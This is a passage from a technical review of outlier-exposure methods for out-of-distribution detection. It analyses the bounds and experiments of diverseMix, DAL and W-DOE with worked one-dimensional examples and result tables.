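Large neural networks can represent very many detectors, so it is useful to see what happens when H contains all of them. Assume that neither A nor T overlaps with P. A detector in H*_A must then accept the ordinary data and flag everything in the support of A. Elsewhere it may do anything. The worst such detector accepts every test outlier outside the support of A, while g′ flags all of them. With π for the share of outliers among the test inputs, the distribution-shift error is

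π · T(inputs outside the support of A).

If half the test inputs are outliers and A covers 30% of them, the shift term is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. This is lower than the error of 0.5 for a detector that never flags anything, but it still allows a detector to miss 70% of outliers. If the bound's other terms add up to 0.15 or more, it no longer guarantees any improvement over never flagging anything.

The complexity term weakens the bound far more than that. A class containing every detector can match any pattern of random signs on distinct inputs, so 2𝔑_M equals 1 regardless of sample size. The figure of 0.35 therefore applies only if sampling error is ignored. A smaller class might reduce the complexity term, but the shift term would then depend on the shapes of the acceptance regions as well as on the support of A.

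### When more diversity lowers the bound

Yao and colleagues define diversity by semantic classes, the kinds of thing that the outliers depict. One auxiliary set is more diverse than another if it contains all of the other set's classes and at least one more. For example, a collection of birds, fish and lorries is more diverse than a collection of birds and fish. The definition does not rank a collection of birds against a collection of lorries, even if the second contains many kinds of lorry.

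According to their Theorem 2, the upper bound on the error of a detector trained with the more diverse outliers is no larger than the bound for a detector trained with the original ones.

1. The diverse set contains the original classes, so a detector that makes no error on the diverse set makes none on the original set.
2. The ideal detectors for the diverse set are therefore a subset of those for the original set.
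3. A supremum over a subset cannot exceed the supremum over the whole set, so the distribution-shift error cannot rise.

Going from the first step to the second requires a detector with zero error. "Ideal" only means "lowest error in the class", and when the lowest error is above zero, adding outliers can change which detectors achieve it. For example, in the interval class, let P again be uniform on [0, 1] and [2, 3], with auxiliary outliers in [5, 6]. The interval [0, 3] makes no error in training. Now add outliers between 1.2 and 1.8 until they form 60% of the auxiliary set. On an equal mixture of ordinary data and outliers, [0, 3] has an error of 0.30, while [0, 1] has an error of 0.25 because it flags half of P. So [0, 1] is now ideal for the diverse set, though it was not for the original one.

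If the test outliers come from [5, 6], training on the diverse set instead of the original raises the test error from 0 to 0.25, all of it from false alarms. The shift term and the constant also rise from 0 to 0.25. Theorem 2 therefore requires a class rich enough to fit the diverse set perfectly, but the class must be small for the complexity term to be useful.

Even with zero training error, comparing two upper bounds does not settle which detector is better. In the running example, suppose an experimenter adds outliers from [−10, −9] to those from [4, 6], and the test outliers lie in [−4, −2]. The interval [−5, 3] is ideal for both auxiliary sets, so the shift term is 0.5 in both cases. Training on the smaller set might return [0, 2], which catches all the test outliers, while training on the larger set might return [−5, 3], which misses them all. Both outcomes are consistent with the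 theorem. More diverse outliers rule out some bad detectors, but the theorem does not determine which of the remaining detectors training returns.

Adding outliers at [−1.5, −1] instead would exclude every interval that extends below −1. The remaining intervals flag all the opposite outliers, even though the added outliers do not overlap with the opposite ones. For the unrestricted class, the shift term would stay at 0.5 because the added outliers cover no part of T. How much a new class of outliers helps therefore depends on which detectors are considered.

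*RODEO* (2025) analyses how diversity affects worst-case error directly, using a simplified model in which ordinary data and outliers form very tight Gaussian clusters. If the auxiliary outliers come from a single cluster, the optimal worst-case error is 50%, because the test outliers may lie far from that cluster. Spreading the centres of the auxiliary clusters over a whole sphere around the ordinary data reduces the error to 0%. This is a stronger conclusion than a comparison of bounds, but it depends on the auxiliary outliers surrounding the ordinary data in every direction, which a set of semantic classes need not do.

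### Semantic classes as coverage

Semantic diversity can serve as a coverage condition if every class of test outlier appears in A and the inputs within each class cover the same region in A and T. The support of T then lies inside the support of A, so the shift term for an unrestricted hypothesis class is zero.

The second assumption is easy to overlook. The proof uses regions of input space, so sharing a semantic class is not enough. Colour photographs and pencil sketches of lorries belong to the same class, but a collection of each may have no image in common. The comparison of two auxiliary sets has the same requirement. If a "more diverse" set includes lorries only as sketches, a detector can make no error on it and still accept the photographs from the original set.

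Adding classes may also bring in ordinary data, since a large web collection is likely to contain some images from classes that the detector should accept. If 10% of A comes from P, a detector that accepts all of P and flags every real outlier has a training error of 0.05 on the equal mixture. No detector can reach zero, so the nesting argument no longer applies as it stands. One remedy is to filter the collection, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) instead changes the penalty on auxiliary data so that training can use mixed collections without cleaning them. Its experiments show that standard outlier exposure performs worse when the auxiliary set is contaminated.

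### Blending outliers with diverseMix

Collecting a more diverse set may be impractical, as Hofmann and colleagues point out for rare machine faults. diverseMix tries to get more out of the outliers already at hand. It takes two auxiliary outliers, x₁ and x₂, and creates a new one,

s·x₁ + (1 − s)·x₂,

with a weight s between 0 and 1. For images, this is a weighted average of the pixel values. The technique comes from Mixup, which blends ordinary training examples and their labels to improve classifiers. An earlier method, MixOE, blends ordinary inputs with outliers, as *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes. On the number line, MixOE could blend an ordinary point at 1 with an outlier at 5 to obtain 3, just outside P. diverseMix would combine the outlier at 5 with another outlier.

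Yao and colleagues assume that blending outliers with different semantics can produce semantics absent from the original set (Assumption 1). Lemma 1 states that the blended set is more diverse than the original, which lets them apply Theorem 2. For the supports to nest, the original outliers must also remain in the training data, either directly or through values of s near 0 and 1.

Blending works well in a simple one-dimensional case. Suppose one class of auxiliary outliers lies on [4, 5] and another on [7, 8]. Blends of one point from each class can fall anywhere between 5 and 7. If the test outliers lie between 5.5 and 6.5, blending reduces the shift term for an unrestricted hypothesis class from 0.5 to 0.

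However, blending cannot produce points beyond the outermost auxiliary outliers. All blends of points in [4, 6] stay in [4, 6], so they cover neither the far outliers on [8, 10] nor the opposite ones on [−4, −2]. In higher dimensions, blends stay within the convex hull of the auxiliary outliers, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Test outliers outside that region must be covered some other way.

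Ordinary data can also lie between two outliers. In the running example, the midpoint of outliers at 4 and −2 is 1, which is in the middle of P. Assuming that blends acquire new semantics does not rule this out, because ordinary data also lie outside the original outlier classes. Applying Theorem 2 therefore requires the further condition that blends do not fall among the ordinary data.

The harm from such blends depends on the weights. Suppose half the auxiliary outliers lie at 4 and half at −2, and the detector is trained on blends of random pairs. Half of the pairs contain one outlier from each side. If s is uniform between 0 and 1, the blends from these mixed pairs spread evenly over [−2, 4], and a third of them fall inside P. One sixth of all training outliers are then indistinguishable from ordinary data. The best detector still accepts [0, 2], but its training error is about 0.083,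 so the zero-error condition fails.

If s instead stays between 0.45 and 0.55, all blends of mixed pairs land between 0.7 and 1.3. When P and the blended outliers are mixed equally, the outliers are denser than the ordinary data in that range, so an unrestricted detector that minimises training error would flag the range, with a false-alarm rate of 30%.

*MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2018) describes the same problem for ordinary Mixup and calls it manifold intrusion. A blend of a handwritten "1" and a handwritten "5" can look like an "8", but Mixup labels it half "1" and half "5". If the training data contain a real "8" at the same point, no classifier can satisfy both labels. The equivalent in outlier exposure would be a detector trained with eights as ordinary data and with ones and fives among its auxiliary outliers. Some of the blended outliers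 would look like eights, which the detector should accept.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments on a reduced version of CIFAR-100, a badly chosen range of mixing weights made the classifier less accurate than it was without Mixup. They propose an adaptive method that uses an additional network to learn where blending is safe. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) also warns that blended examples can contradict one another, and proposes a local form of Mixup. An experimenter using diverseMix could check for collisions too, because the condition involves only blends and ordinary data, but could not check whether the blends cover T without knowing something about T.

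Collisions are probably less common with photographs than on a line, because the average of two unrelated photographs usually looks like a double exposure, which few classifiers have among their ordinary data. But test outliers are seldom double exposures either. If the blends lie away from all natural photographs, they add new classes to A without covering any natural image in T. In that case, Lemma 1 and Theorem 2 can both hold while the shift term for an unrestricted class does not change.

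Any improvement on natural outliers would then have to come from how blending restricts the detector. Guo and colleagues interpret Mixup as regularization that limits how a classifier behaves between its training examples. Requiring a detector to flag the inputs between two outliers may likewise produce a simpler boundary that happens to catch more of T. This is a plausible explanation for gains from diverseMix, but it is different from semantic coverage, and Theorem 2 contains no term for it.

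### Experiments and later work

The toy experiment of Yao and colleagues separates the two questions fairly well because it directly changes the number of auxiliary classes. When they increase the number of outlier clusters in their two-dimensional example from ten to 1,000, the detector recognises outliers much more broadly. The coverage argument predicts this improvement, since 1,000 clusters can fill much of a plane. The experiment is less informative about images, where no feasible number of classes could fill the input space.

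Yao and colleagues also test diverseMix with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ordinary data and on larger benchmarks, and report better detection than with earlier methods. These results support diverseMix as a practical method but are weaker evidence for the theorem. Blending changes both the training procedure and the classes of outlier, and either change could explain a lower FPR95.

Later work has found gains without adding to the auxiliary outliers. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) changes their labels instead. It argues that the usual target, equal probabilities for every class, discards useful information. For example, a school bus is an outlier for a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, but it resembles a truck more than a cat. The method softens the classifier's own output and uses the result as the training target. If the classifier gives a school bus probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and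 0.8, dividing its logits (the scores before the softmax) by 2 yields a target of about 0.59 for "truck" instead of one third.

The table shows the percentage-point reductions in FPR95 that Wan and colleagues report relative to standard outlier exposure. "Near" outliers resemble the ordinary classes more closely than "far" ones.

| Ordinary data | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.40 | 2.51 |
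| CIFAR-100 | 0.64 | 9.11 |
| ImageNet-200 | 2.02 | 2.10 |

The large gain on far outliers for CIFAR-100 suggests that limited diversity was not the only obstacle there. The supporting theory has a weakness similar to Theorem 2's. Wan and colleagues derive an upper bound on the separation between the average scores of ordinary data and outliers, and argue that equal labels keep this bound lower than it could be. Raising the bound allows more separation but does not guarantee it.

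*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also concentrates on how training uses the outliers. The method learns one low-dimensional subspace for the internal features of ordinary data and another for those of auxiliary outliers. It then scores an input by how much better the first subspace reconstructs its features than the second does. The paper reports significant gains over recent methods on several benchmarks. The coverage problem remains, however, because the second subspace describes only the structure present in A. If neither subspace can reconstruct a new kind of outlier, both errors are large, and their difference may be of little use in deciding whether to flag it.

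Broader exposure can also reduce classification accuracy, which the disagreement bound does not measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) finds that outlier exposure improves detection on most benchmarks where the outliers belong to new classes, but that it significantly reduces accuracy on ordinary data and, compared with standard training, on familiar objects whose appearance has changed. The bound counts only wrong decisions to accept or flag inputs from P and T, so a classifier can lose accuracy on inputs it rightly accepts without changing the quantity that Theorem 1 controls.

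## The Wasserstein bound and worst-case training

Yao and colleagues compare sets of outliers by the classes they contain. Wang and colleagues instead use the distance between A and T, both in a bound and in a training method. The method, Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL), trains the detector on the hardest outliers within a chosen distance of the auxiliary ones.

### The basic bound

The Wasserstein-1 distance W(A, T) is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn A into T. In the running example, with P on [0, 2] and A on [4, 6], each auxiliary outlier must move 4 units to match the far outliers and 8 units to match the opposite ones.

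The bound limits the average loss on outliers, not the missed-outlier rate itself. Let ℓ(x) be a detector's outlier loss at x. DAL uses the outlier-exposure penalty H(U; f(x)), shifted so that its minimum is zero. Suppose that ℓ is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving an input by a distance d changes the loss by at most L·d. Take the cheapest way of moving A onto T, and let x be an auxiliary outlier and x′ its destination. Then

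E_T[ℓ] − E_A[ℓ] = E[ ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x) ] ≤ L · E[ |x′ − x| ] = L · W(A, T),

and therefore

E_T[ℓ] ≤ E_A[ℓ] + L · W(A, T).

The full version adds the classification loss and terms for sampling error. A finite L exists if the inputs and the network's weights are bounded and its activation functions are Lipschitz, but L may be very large.

A limit on the average loss also limits missed outliers. If the loss is at least c on every input the detector accepts, then R_T(h) is at most E_T[ℓ]/c. For example, suppose there are ten classes and the detector accepts inputs whose largest class probability is at least 0.9. The loss on accepted inputs is then at least 1.76, so an average loss of 0.25 means the detector misses at most 14% of outliers.

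The argument has to go through the loss because the decision to accept or flag jumps at the threshold. Two outliers can have arbitrarily close scores on opposite sides of the threshold, so the detector catches one and misses the other. *MEMSAD* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned entries in the memories of AI agents, makes this point about detection rates and addresses it by assuming that the scores of the old and new attacks have densities of at most g. The gap between the two cumulative distributions then changes by at most g per unit of score, so a gap of Δ at the threshold requires a Wasserstein distance of at least Δ²/g. A distance of W between the score distributions therefore allows a gap of at most √(gW). With g = 0.5 and W = 0.02, the detection rates can differ by up to 0.1.

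An advantage of the Wasserstein distance is that it doesn't require A and T to overlap. In the earlier striped example, half of A's probability lies outside the support of T, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.005 because no outlier has to move far.

### Training on the worst distribution within a radius

In the training objective, DAL replaces the average loss on A with the worst average loss over all distributions within a radius r of A:

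S(r) = sup { E_D[ℓ] : W(A, D) ≤ r }.

This is a form of distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model against the worst case in a set of distributions. Other versions only reweight the auxiliary outliers. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023) points out that they assume A and T have the same support, which is often false. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions that put mass where A has none.

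Searching directly over every distribution in the ball is impractical. DAL uses an equivalent dual form:

S(r) = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γr + E_A[ sup_x′ ( ℓ(x′) − γ|x′ − x| ) ] }.

Here γ is the penalty per unit of distance. For a fixed γ, each auxiliary outlier x moves to the point x′ that maximizes the loss minus γ times the distance from x. The moves are independent, so with m training outliers the search over distributions becomes m separate searches for a point.

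One half of the equivalence is easy to check. For any distribution D in the ball, the average distance moved is at most r, so E_D[ℓ] is at most γr plus the average of ℓ(x′) − γ|x′ − x|. Moving each outlier x to the point x′ that maximizes this difference can only increase the average. Every γ therefore gives an upper bound on S(r), and the duality theorem states that the smallest of these bounds equals S(r). No γ above L is needed, because at γ = L no move raises the loss by more than the penalty γ|x′ − x|.

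### What the radius does to the bound

Theorem 3 of Wang and colleagues relates the loss on T to S(r). If r is at least W(A, T), then T lies in the ball and E_T[ℓ] ≤ S(r). If r is smaller, consider a mixture that draws from T with probability r/W(A, T) and from A otherwise. Its distance from A is r, so it lies in the ball, and its distance from T is W(A, T) − r. Applying the basic bound to the mixture and T gives

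E_T[ℓ] ≤ S(r) + L · max( W(A, T) − r, 0 ).

The theorem weights the outlier loss by λ, as in the outlier-exposure objective, and adds the classification loss and sampling error. For the detector that training selects, the total loss on P and T is at most the sum of

- the lowest value in the class of classification loss plus λ·S(r);
- the bias term, λL · max( W(A, T) − r, 0 );
- the sampling terms.

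Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a larger radius shrinks the bias term but raises the worst-case loss, because the detector has to handle harder outliers. But increasing r by a small amount δ raises the worst-case loss S(r) by at most Lδ, and it lowers the bias by exactly Lδ while r is below W(A, T). Ignoring sampling error, the bound therefore never gets worse as r grows towards W(A, T), and it never improves after that. The best radius is W(A, T), which an experimenter cannot know without knowing T.

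At that radius the bias disappears and the limit on E_T[ℓ] is S(W(A, T)). This bound can be useful only if W(A, T) < W(A, P), meaning that T is closer to A than the ordinary data are. Otherwise the ball contains P, and the bound must allow for outliers that look exactly like ordinary data. A good classifier is confident on P, so its outlier loss there is high, and the bound is at least that high.

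The radius r also affects the sampling error. With m auxiliary outliers, one term in the theorem is proportional to 1/(r√m). Reducing r from 1 to 0.1 makes this term ten times as large, and offsetting that would take a hundred times as many outliers. The term grows without limit as r approaches zero, even though plain outlier exposure, which corresponds to r = 0, has a finite sampling error.

This growth comes from the proof, which uses the fact that γ need not exceed about 2M/r, where M is the largest possible loss. But γ need not exceed L either, and a corollary with stronger smoothness assumptions replaces M/r with the smaller of L and M/r. A small radius therefore does not require an enormous sample when L is moderate.

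### The bound in the one-dimensional example

Suppose a detector accepts x ≤ 2 and flags everything above. Its outlier loss is 1 up to x = 2, falls linearly to 0 at x = 4, and stays at 0 after that. Then L = 0.5, the loss on A is zero, and R_T(h) ≤ E_T[ℓ] because every accepted input has a loss of 1. For far outliers, the basic shift term is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the bound is vacuous even though their actual loss is zero.

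To find S(r), consider which auxiliary outliers an adversary would move. Moving an outlier from x to 2 raises its loss by 1 and uses x − 2 units of distance, so the cheapest ones to move are those nearest 4. Moving all outliers between 4 and 4 + u shifts a share u/2 of the mass and uses an average distance of ((2 + u)² − 4)/4. Setting this equal to r gives

S(r) = √(1 + r) − 1, for r up to 3.

With r = 1.25, for example, the half of A on [4, 5] moves to 2. Those outliers travel 2.5 units on average, or 1.25 averaged over all of A, and the worst-case loss is 0.5. With r = 3, all the outliers can move to the edge of P because their average position is 5, so the worst-case loss is 1.

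The table also gives the bias term for far outliers and for two other test distributions. One is A shifted slightly right, to [4.5, 6.5]. The other lies between P and A, on [2, 4].

| Radius r | Worst-case loss S(r) | Bound, T on [8, 10] | Bound, T on [4.5, 6.5] | Bound, T on [2, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.97 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
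| 2 | 0.73 | 1.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual loss | | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

No radius brings the bound for far outliers below 1. Up to r = 3 the bound is √(1 + r) + 1 − r/2, which falls from 2 to 1.5. It then falls to 1 at r = 4 and stays there. Changing the slope of the loss would not help, because as long as the loss is 1 at the edge of P, the worst-case loss at radius 4 is 1, and the bound can never be lower than that.

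For T on [4.5, 6.5], the distance is 0.5 and the basic bound of 0.25 is already useful. The best radius lowers the bound only to 0.22, and any radius above about 0.56 makes it worse. Worst-case training improves the bound more when T lies between P and A. In that case, the basic bound is vacuous, but a radius of 2 lowers it to 0.73.

The bound handles far outliers poorly because the Wasserstein distance ignores the direction in which outliers move. Moving them away from the ordinary data makes them easier for this detector to catch, but it adds as much to the bound as moving them the same distance towards the ordinary data.

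A few very distant outliers can also dominate the Wasserstein distance. Suppose that 99% of T comes from A and 1% lies 1,000 units away. The distance is 10 and the shift term is 5, but the average loss can rise by at most 0.01, because the loss never exceeds 1. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) addresses a related problem, in which corrupted training points distort the distance. It uses a set of distributions that allows small movements of the data and arbitrary changes to a fraction ε of the points. A similar allowance in outlier exposure would reduce the penalty in this example from 5 to 0.01.

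### From the theorem to the algorithm

DAL does not search for the worst images. It searches among embeddings, the internal features that the network passes to its last layer. A training step on CIFAR uses 256 auxiliary outliers and works as follows:

1. The algorithm adds a small random perturbation to the embedding of each outlier.
2. It adjusts each perturbation by ten steps of gradient ascent on the outlier loss minus γ times the perturbation's size.
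3. It raises γ if the average size exceeds r and lowers γ otherwise, keeping it between zero and a preset maximum.
4. It updates the network to reduce the loss on the perturbed outliers together with the classification loss on ordinary data.

Gradient ascent may miss the worst point, so the loss the algorithm minimises can be lower than S(r). The algorithm enforces the radius only through gradual changes in γ, so the average perturbation can exceed it during training.

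Using embeddings creates a larger gap between theorem and practice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 3 can apply only to the embedding space, and that the ball may not include the real outliers. But the embedding changes as the network trains, so the distance between the embedded A and T changes too. The scale of the embedding is also arbitrary. Halving all of a network's embeddings and doubling the weights in its last layer leaves its predictions the same, but halves the distance between A and T and doubles L. A radius of 10 then covers twice as much of that distance as before.

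Freezing the features removes this problem because it fixes the embedding space. With frozen features on CIFAR-100, DAL lowered the average FPR95 from 50.09% to 43.37%. When training could also change the features, a setting the theorem does not cover, the reduction was about twice as large, from 43.14% to 29.68%.

Wang and colleagues report neither L nor W(A, T) for their image experiments, so readers cannot tell whether the bound was below the trivial value in any of them. An upper limit on L would be easy to calculate in the embedding space because the last layer is linear. With DAL's measure of distance, the sum of the absolute changes in the features, L is at most the largest difference between one class's weight on a feature and that feature's average weight over all classes.

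The Wasserstein distance is harder to obtain. For one-dimensional scores, an experimenter can estimate it by sorting two samples of equal size and averaging the gaps between values of the same rank. *MEMSAD* recommends doing this with a validation set. As with the divergence, the estimate requires a sample from T, which outlier exposure lacks, but benchmark users could calculate the distance afterwards and check whether it predicts the detector's errors.

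Wang and colleagues chose r by comparing results for 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 on held-out validation data. They chose 10 for both CIFAR datasets and 0.1 for ImageNet. If the validation outliers come from A, this procedure provides no information about W(A, T), and the theorem's best radius for those outliers would be zero. The chosen radius is then better understood as an ordinary training setting than as an estimate of how far T might be from A.

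### Results with DAL

The CIFAR experiments used 80 Million Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers and five test sets, including textures, house numbers and photographs of places. In the main comparison, plain outlier exposure was trained for 10 passes through the training data and DAL for 50. In a further test, both were trained for 50.

| Method | Average FPR95, CIFAR-10 | Average FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
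|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, 10 epochs | 4.67% | 43.14% |
| Outlier exposure, 50 epochs | 3.07% | 37.35% |
| DAL, 50 epochs | 2.68% | 29.68% |

Longer training alone accounts for most of the difference on CIFAR-10 and over two fifths of it on CIFAR-100. The remaining gain of 7.67 percentage points on CIFAR-100 is much larger than the variation between runs. DAL's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 0.29 points across five random seeds.

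The gain on CIFAR-100 varied widely between test sets. Compared with 10 epochs of outlier exposure, DAL reduced FPR95 from 46.73% to 19.35% on house numbers, but only from 16.30% to 16.05% on one set of scenes. The distance from A to each test set might explain the variation. Without measurements of those distances, the results support DAL as a method more than they support the bound.

Wang and colleagues also tested outliers that closely resemble the ordinary images, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data. DAL lowered FPR95 from 29.40% to 25.45% on CIFAR-100 images, from 6.76% to 5.60% on resized ImageNet images, and from 1.75% to 1.39% on a set of scenes. They attribute these reductions to training on perturbed outliers near the ordinary data. In the one-dimensional example, the adversary moves outliers to the edge of P, which fits that explanation. Theorem 3 gives little further support, because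 its guarantee is vacuous if these test outliers are as far from A as the ordinary images are.

The effect of the radius was far from smooth. The results below come from a grid of settings that keeps the other parameters the same as in the main experiments.

| Radius r | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.91% | 34.03% |
| 0.1 | 2.98% | 33.64% |
| 1 | 2.56% | 30.43% |
| 10 | 2.58% | 33.75% |
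| 100 | 95.48% | 96.58% |

At r = 100 the detectors did no better than ones that ignore their input. This matches the theory, because too large a ball lets the outliers move into the ordinary data, and no classifier can then be confident on one and uncertain on the other. At smaller radii, changing r a thousandfold made little difference. The CIFAR-100 figure at r = 10 is about four points worse than the main result for nominally the same settings, so the small differences between the other radii may not mean much.

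The evidence is weaker on ImageNet. The reported average FPR95 is 52.60% for outlier exposure and 46.57% for DAL when both use the largest softmax probability as the score. But outlier exposure's figures on the four test sets average 47.93%, so at least one published number must be wrong. If the individual figures are correct, DAL's advantage is only about 1.4 points.

### Perturbing the model instead of the data

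Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *W-DOE*, combine the Wasserstein ball with a different way of creating outliers. Their method perturbs the network's weights and leaves the auxiliary images unchanged. For a layer with weights W, inputs z and activation function σ,

σ( [W(I + εB)] z ) = σ( W [(I + εB) z] ),

where I is the identity matrix, B is the perturbation and ε its strength. Changing the weights therefore has the same effect on the output as changing the inputs to the layer. In one dimension, halving the weight on x makes the detector treat an outlier at 4 as if it were at 2. Training the network to flag the original images while its weights are perturbed resembles training it on transformed images.

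Sharing one change of weights across the whole batch takes less computation than finding a separate perturbation for every image, but it also restricts the search. In the one-dimensional example, the worst case at r = 1.25 moves half of the outliers to 2 and leaves the rest in place, which a single rescaling of x cannot do. Wang and colleagues show that perturbed weights correspond to a new data distribution, but they measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and acknowledge a gap between this and the Wasserstein distance used in the search.

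*Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* introduced DOE, the earlier version of the method, which had no Wasserstein constraint. W-DOE adds a penalty on how far the perturbation moves the embeddings. The penalty weight γ is fixed in advance, at 4 for CIFAR and 5 for ImageNet, so the algorithm never sets a radius directly. In the running example, a weight of 1/3 corresponds to a radius of 1.25, while any weight above 0.5 leaves every outlier where it is. The radius for a given weight depends on the loss and changes as the detector learns.

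The theory replaces worst-case loss with worst-case regret. The regret on a distribution D is the detector's outlier loss on D minus the lowest outlier loss that any model in the class can achieve on D. Wang and colleagues prefer regret because a network may be unable to fit some outliers, and training should concentrate on the outliers on which it can improve. Their Theorem 5 has the same bias term as DAL's Theorem 3 and adds the lowest achievable outlier loss on T.

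With the standard outlier loss, however, regret equals loss if the model class contains a network whose last layer is all zeros. Such a network gives every label the same probability on every input, so its outlier loss is zero on every distribution. The amount subtracted from the loss to get regret is then always zero, and so is the extra term in Theorem 5. W-DOE still trains differently from DAL because it approximates regret by the size of a gradient.

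Theorem 5 also has no factor of 1/r in its sampling error. Its proof applies a standard sampling bound to every distribution in the ball, as if the experimenter had m outliers from each, but the actual sample comes only from A. DAL's proof addresses this problem by using the dual form, so its sampling term is better justified.

A one-dimensional simulation shows both the benefit of worst-case training and the looseness of the bound. The ordinary data, the test outliers (T) and the auxiliary outliers (A) follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5, cut off at three standard deviations from the mean. The ordinary data have mean −2.5 and the test outliers 0.5. The auxiliary mean is 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, which puts A at a distance of 1, 2 or 3 from T. Plain outlier exposure places the boundary halfway between the ordinary and auxiliary means, so it misses about 2%, 16% or 50% of test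 outliers, respectively.

For the auxiliary mean of 3.5, Wang and colleagues then move the boundary a distance r towards the ordinary data. With r equal to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the missed-outlier rate falls from 50% to about 27%, 12% and 4%, with no false alarms. The bias term in the theorem disappears only at r = 3, which would put the boundary in the middle of the ordinary data and flag half of it as outliers.

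The simulation also places the test outliers between P and A, where the method works best. If their mean were −5.5, on the other side of the ordinary data, the detector would miss all of them at each of these radii.

In image experiments, W-DOE reduced average FPR95 relative to outlier exposure by 8.33 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 20.27 on CIFAR-100 and 24.55 on ImageNet. The CIFAR experiments used Tiny-ImageNet-200 as auxiliary outliers, so the figures are not directly comparable with DAL's. Part of the improvement probably comes from W-DOE's use of the largest logit as its score instead of the largest softmax probability. A separate comparison over five runs used the largest logit for all the methods.

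| Method, scored by largest logit | Average FPR95, CIFAR-10 | Average FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 6.02% | 35.17% |
| DOE | 5.60% | 26.48% |
| W-DOE | 4.77% | 23.55% |

DOE, which has no Wasserstein constraint, already achieved most of the gain on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues argue that the constraint also makes training more stable, but the standard deviation on CIFAR-100 fell only from 0.98 to 0.94 points.

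W-DOE was also tested with ordinary images mixed into the auxiliary set. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and 10% contamination, W-DOE had an FPR95 of 30.82%, compared with 40.51% for outlier exposure. At 50% contamination, W-DOE did worse than outlier exposure (60.87% versus 56.51%), while a method designed for contaminated outliers reached 47.85%. Worst-case training plausibly explains the reversal. When many auxiliary images are ordinary, the search for the hardest outliers begins among images that the detector should accept, and training then lowers the classifier's confidence on them.

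## Coverage as a bounded density ratio, and synthetic outliers that supply it

The Wasserstein bound depends on how far the test outliers lie from the auxiliary ones, whereas coverage depends on how common auxiliary outliers are in the places where test outliers fall. If auxiliary outliers are reasonably common in all of those places, a detector that misses few outliers from A cannot miss many from T.

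### The multiplicative bound

Write a(x) and t(x) for the densities of A and T, and suppose that t(x) ≤ w·a(x) for every x. A detector misses exactly the outliers in its acceptance region C_h, so

R_T(h) = ∫_{C_h} t(x) dx ≤ w ∫_{C_h} a(x) dx = w · R_A(h).

w is at least 1, and it can equal 1 only if A and T are the same distribution. The inequality holds for every detector, so it doesn't require a hypothesis class, a smooth loss or an ideal detector. It is vacuous when R_A(h) is at least 1/w.

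No better bound is possible without further assumptions. Let A be uniform on [4, 6] and T uniform on [4, 4.4], where T is five times as dense as A, so w = 5. A detector that accepts everything up to 4.04 misses 2% of A and 10% of T, which equals the bound of 5 × 2%. In the earlier example where T is one of 100 equally common classes in A, w is 100, so a detector that misses 1% of A may miss all of T.

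The factor w also multiplies the sampling error. For the 120 whole-number intervals and 1,000 auxiliary outliers, Hoeffding's inequality gave R_A ≤ 0.062. With w = 5 this becomes R_T ≤ 0.31, and with w above 16 the bound is vacuous. A sharper bound holds for detectors that miss no training outliers. A detector with a true missed-outlier rate of ε catches all m training outliers with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−mε). With N candidates this gives R_A ≤ ln(N/δ)/m, or 0.0078, so w = 5 gives R_T ≤ 0.039. As w grows, keeping the bound on R_T fixed requires w times as many auxiliary outliers with this version and w² times as many with the Hoeffding version.

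### Partial coverage

A single region where T is much denser than A makes w very large, even if few test outliers fall there. To limit the damage, choose any w and split the acceptance region in two. Where t(x) ≤ w·a(x), the multiplicative argument applies. Elsewhere, assume the worst, that the detector misses everything. Then

R_T(h) ≤ w · R_A(h) + T(inputs where t > w·a).

If w = 5, the missed-outlier rate on A is 2%, and 10% of test outliers are not covered, the bound is 5 × 2% + 10% = 20%.

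The best w depends on how well the detector does on A. Suppose the density ratio is at most 2 for 60% of test outliers, at most 5 for 90% and at most 50 for 99%.

| Chosen w | Uncovered share | Bound if R_A = 2% | Bound if R_A = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 44% | 40.2% |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 1% | vacuous | 6% |

Lowering R_A makes a larger w affordable, so more of the test outliers count as covered. The uncovered share then sets the limit.

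In the running example, the far and opposite outliers have no coverage, because a(x) is zero wherever they fall. No finite w satisfies the condition, the uncovered share is 100% for every w, and the partial bound is 1. A bound of 1 is reasonable for the opposite outliers but too pessimistic for the far ones, which are caught by every detector that accepts a single interval and makes no training errors. The density ratio does not depend on the shape of the acceptance region, so the bound must also cover a detector that accepts [0, 2] and [8, 10] and flags everything else.

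### Weight ratios and Rényi divergence

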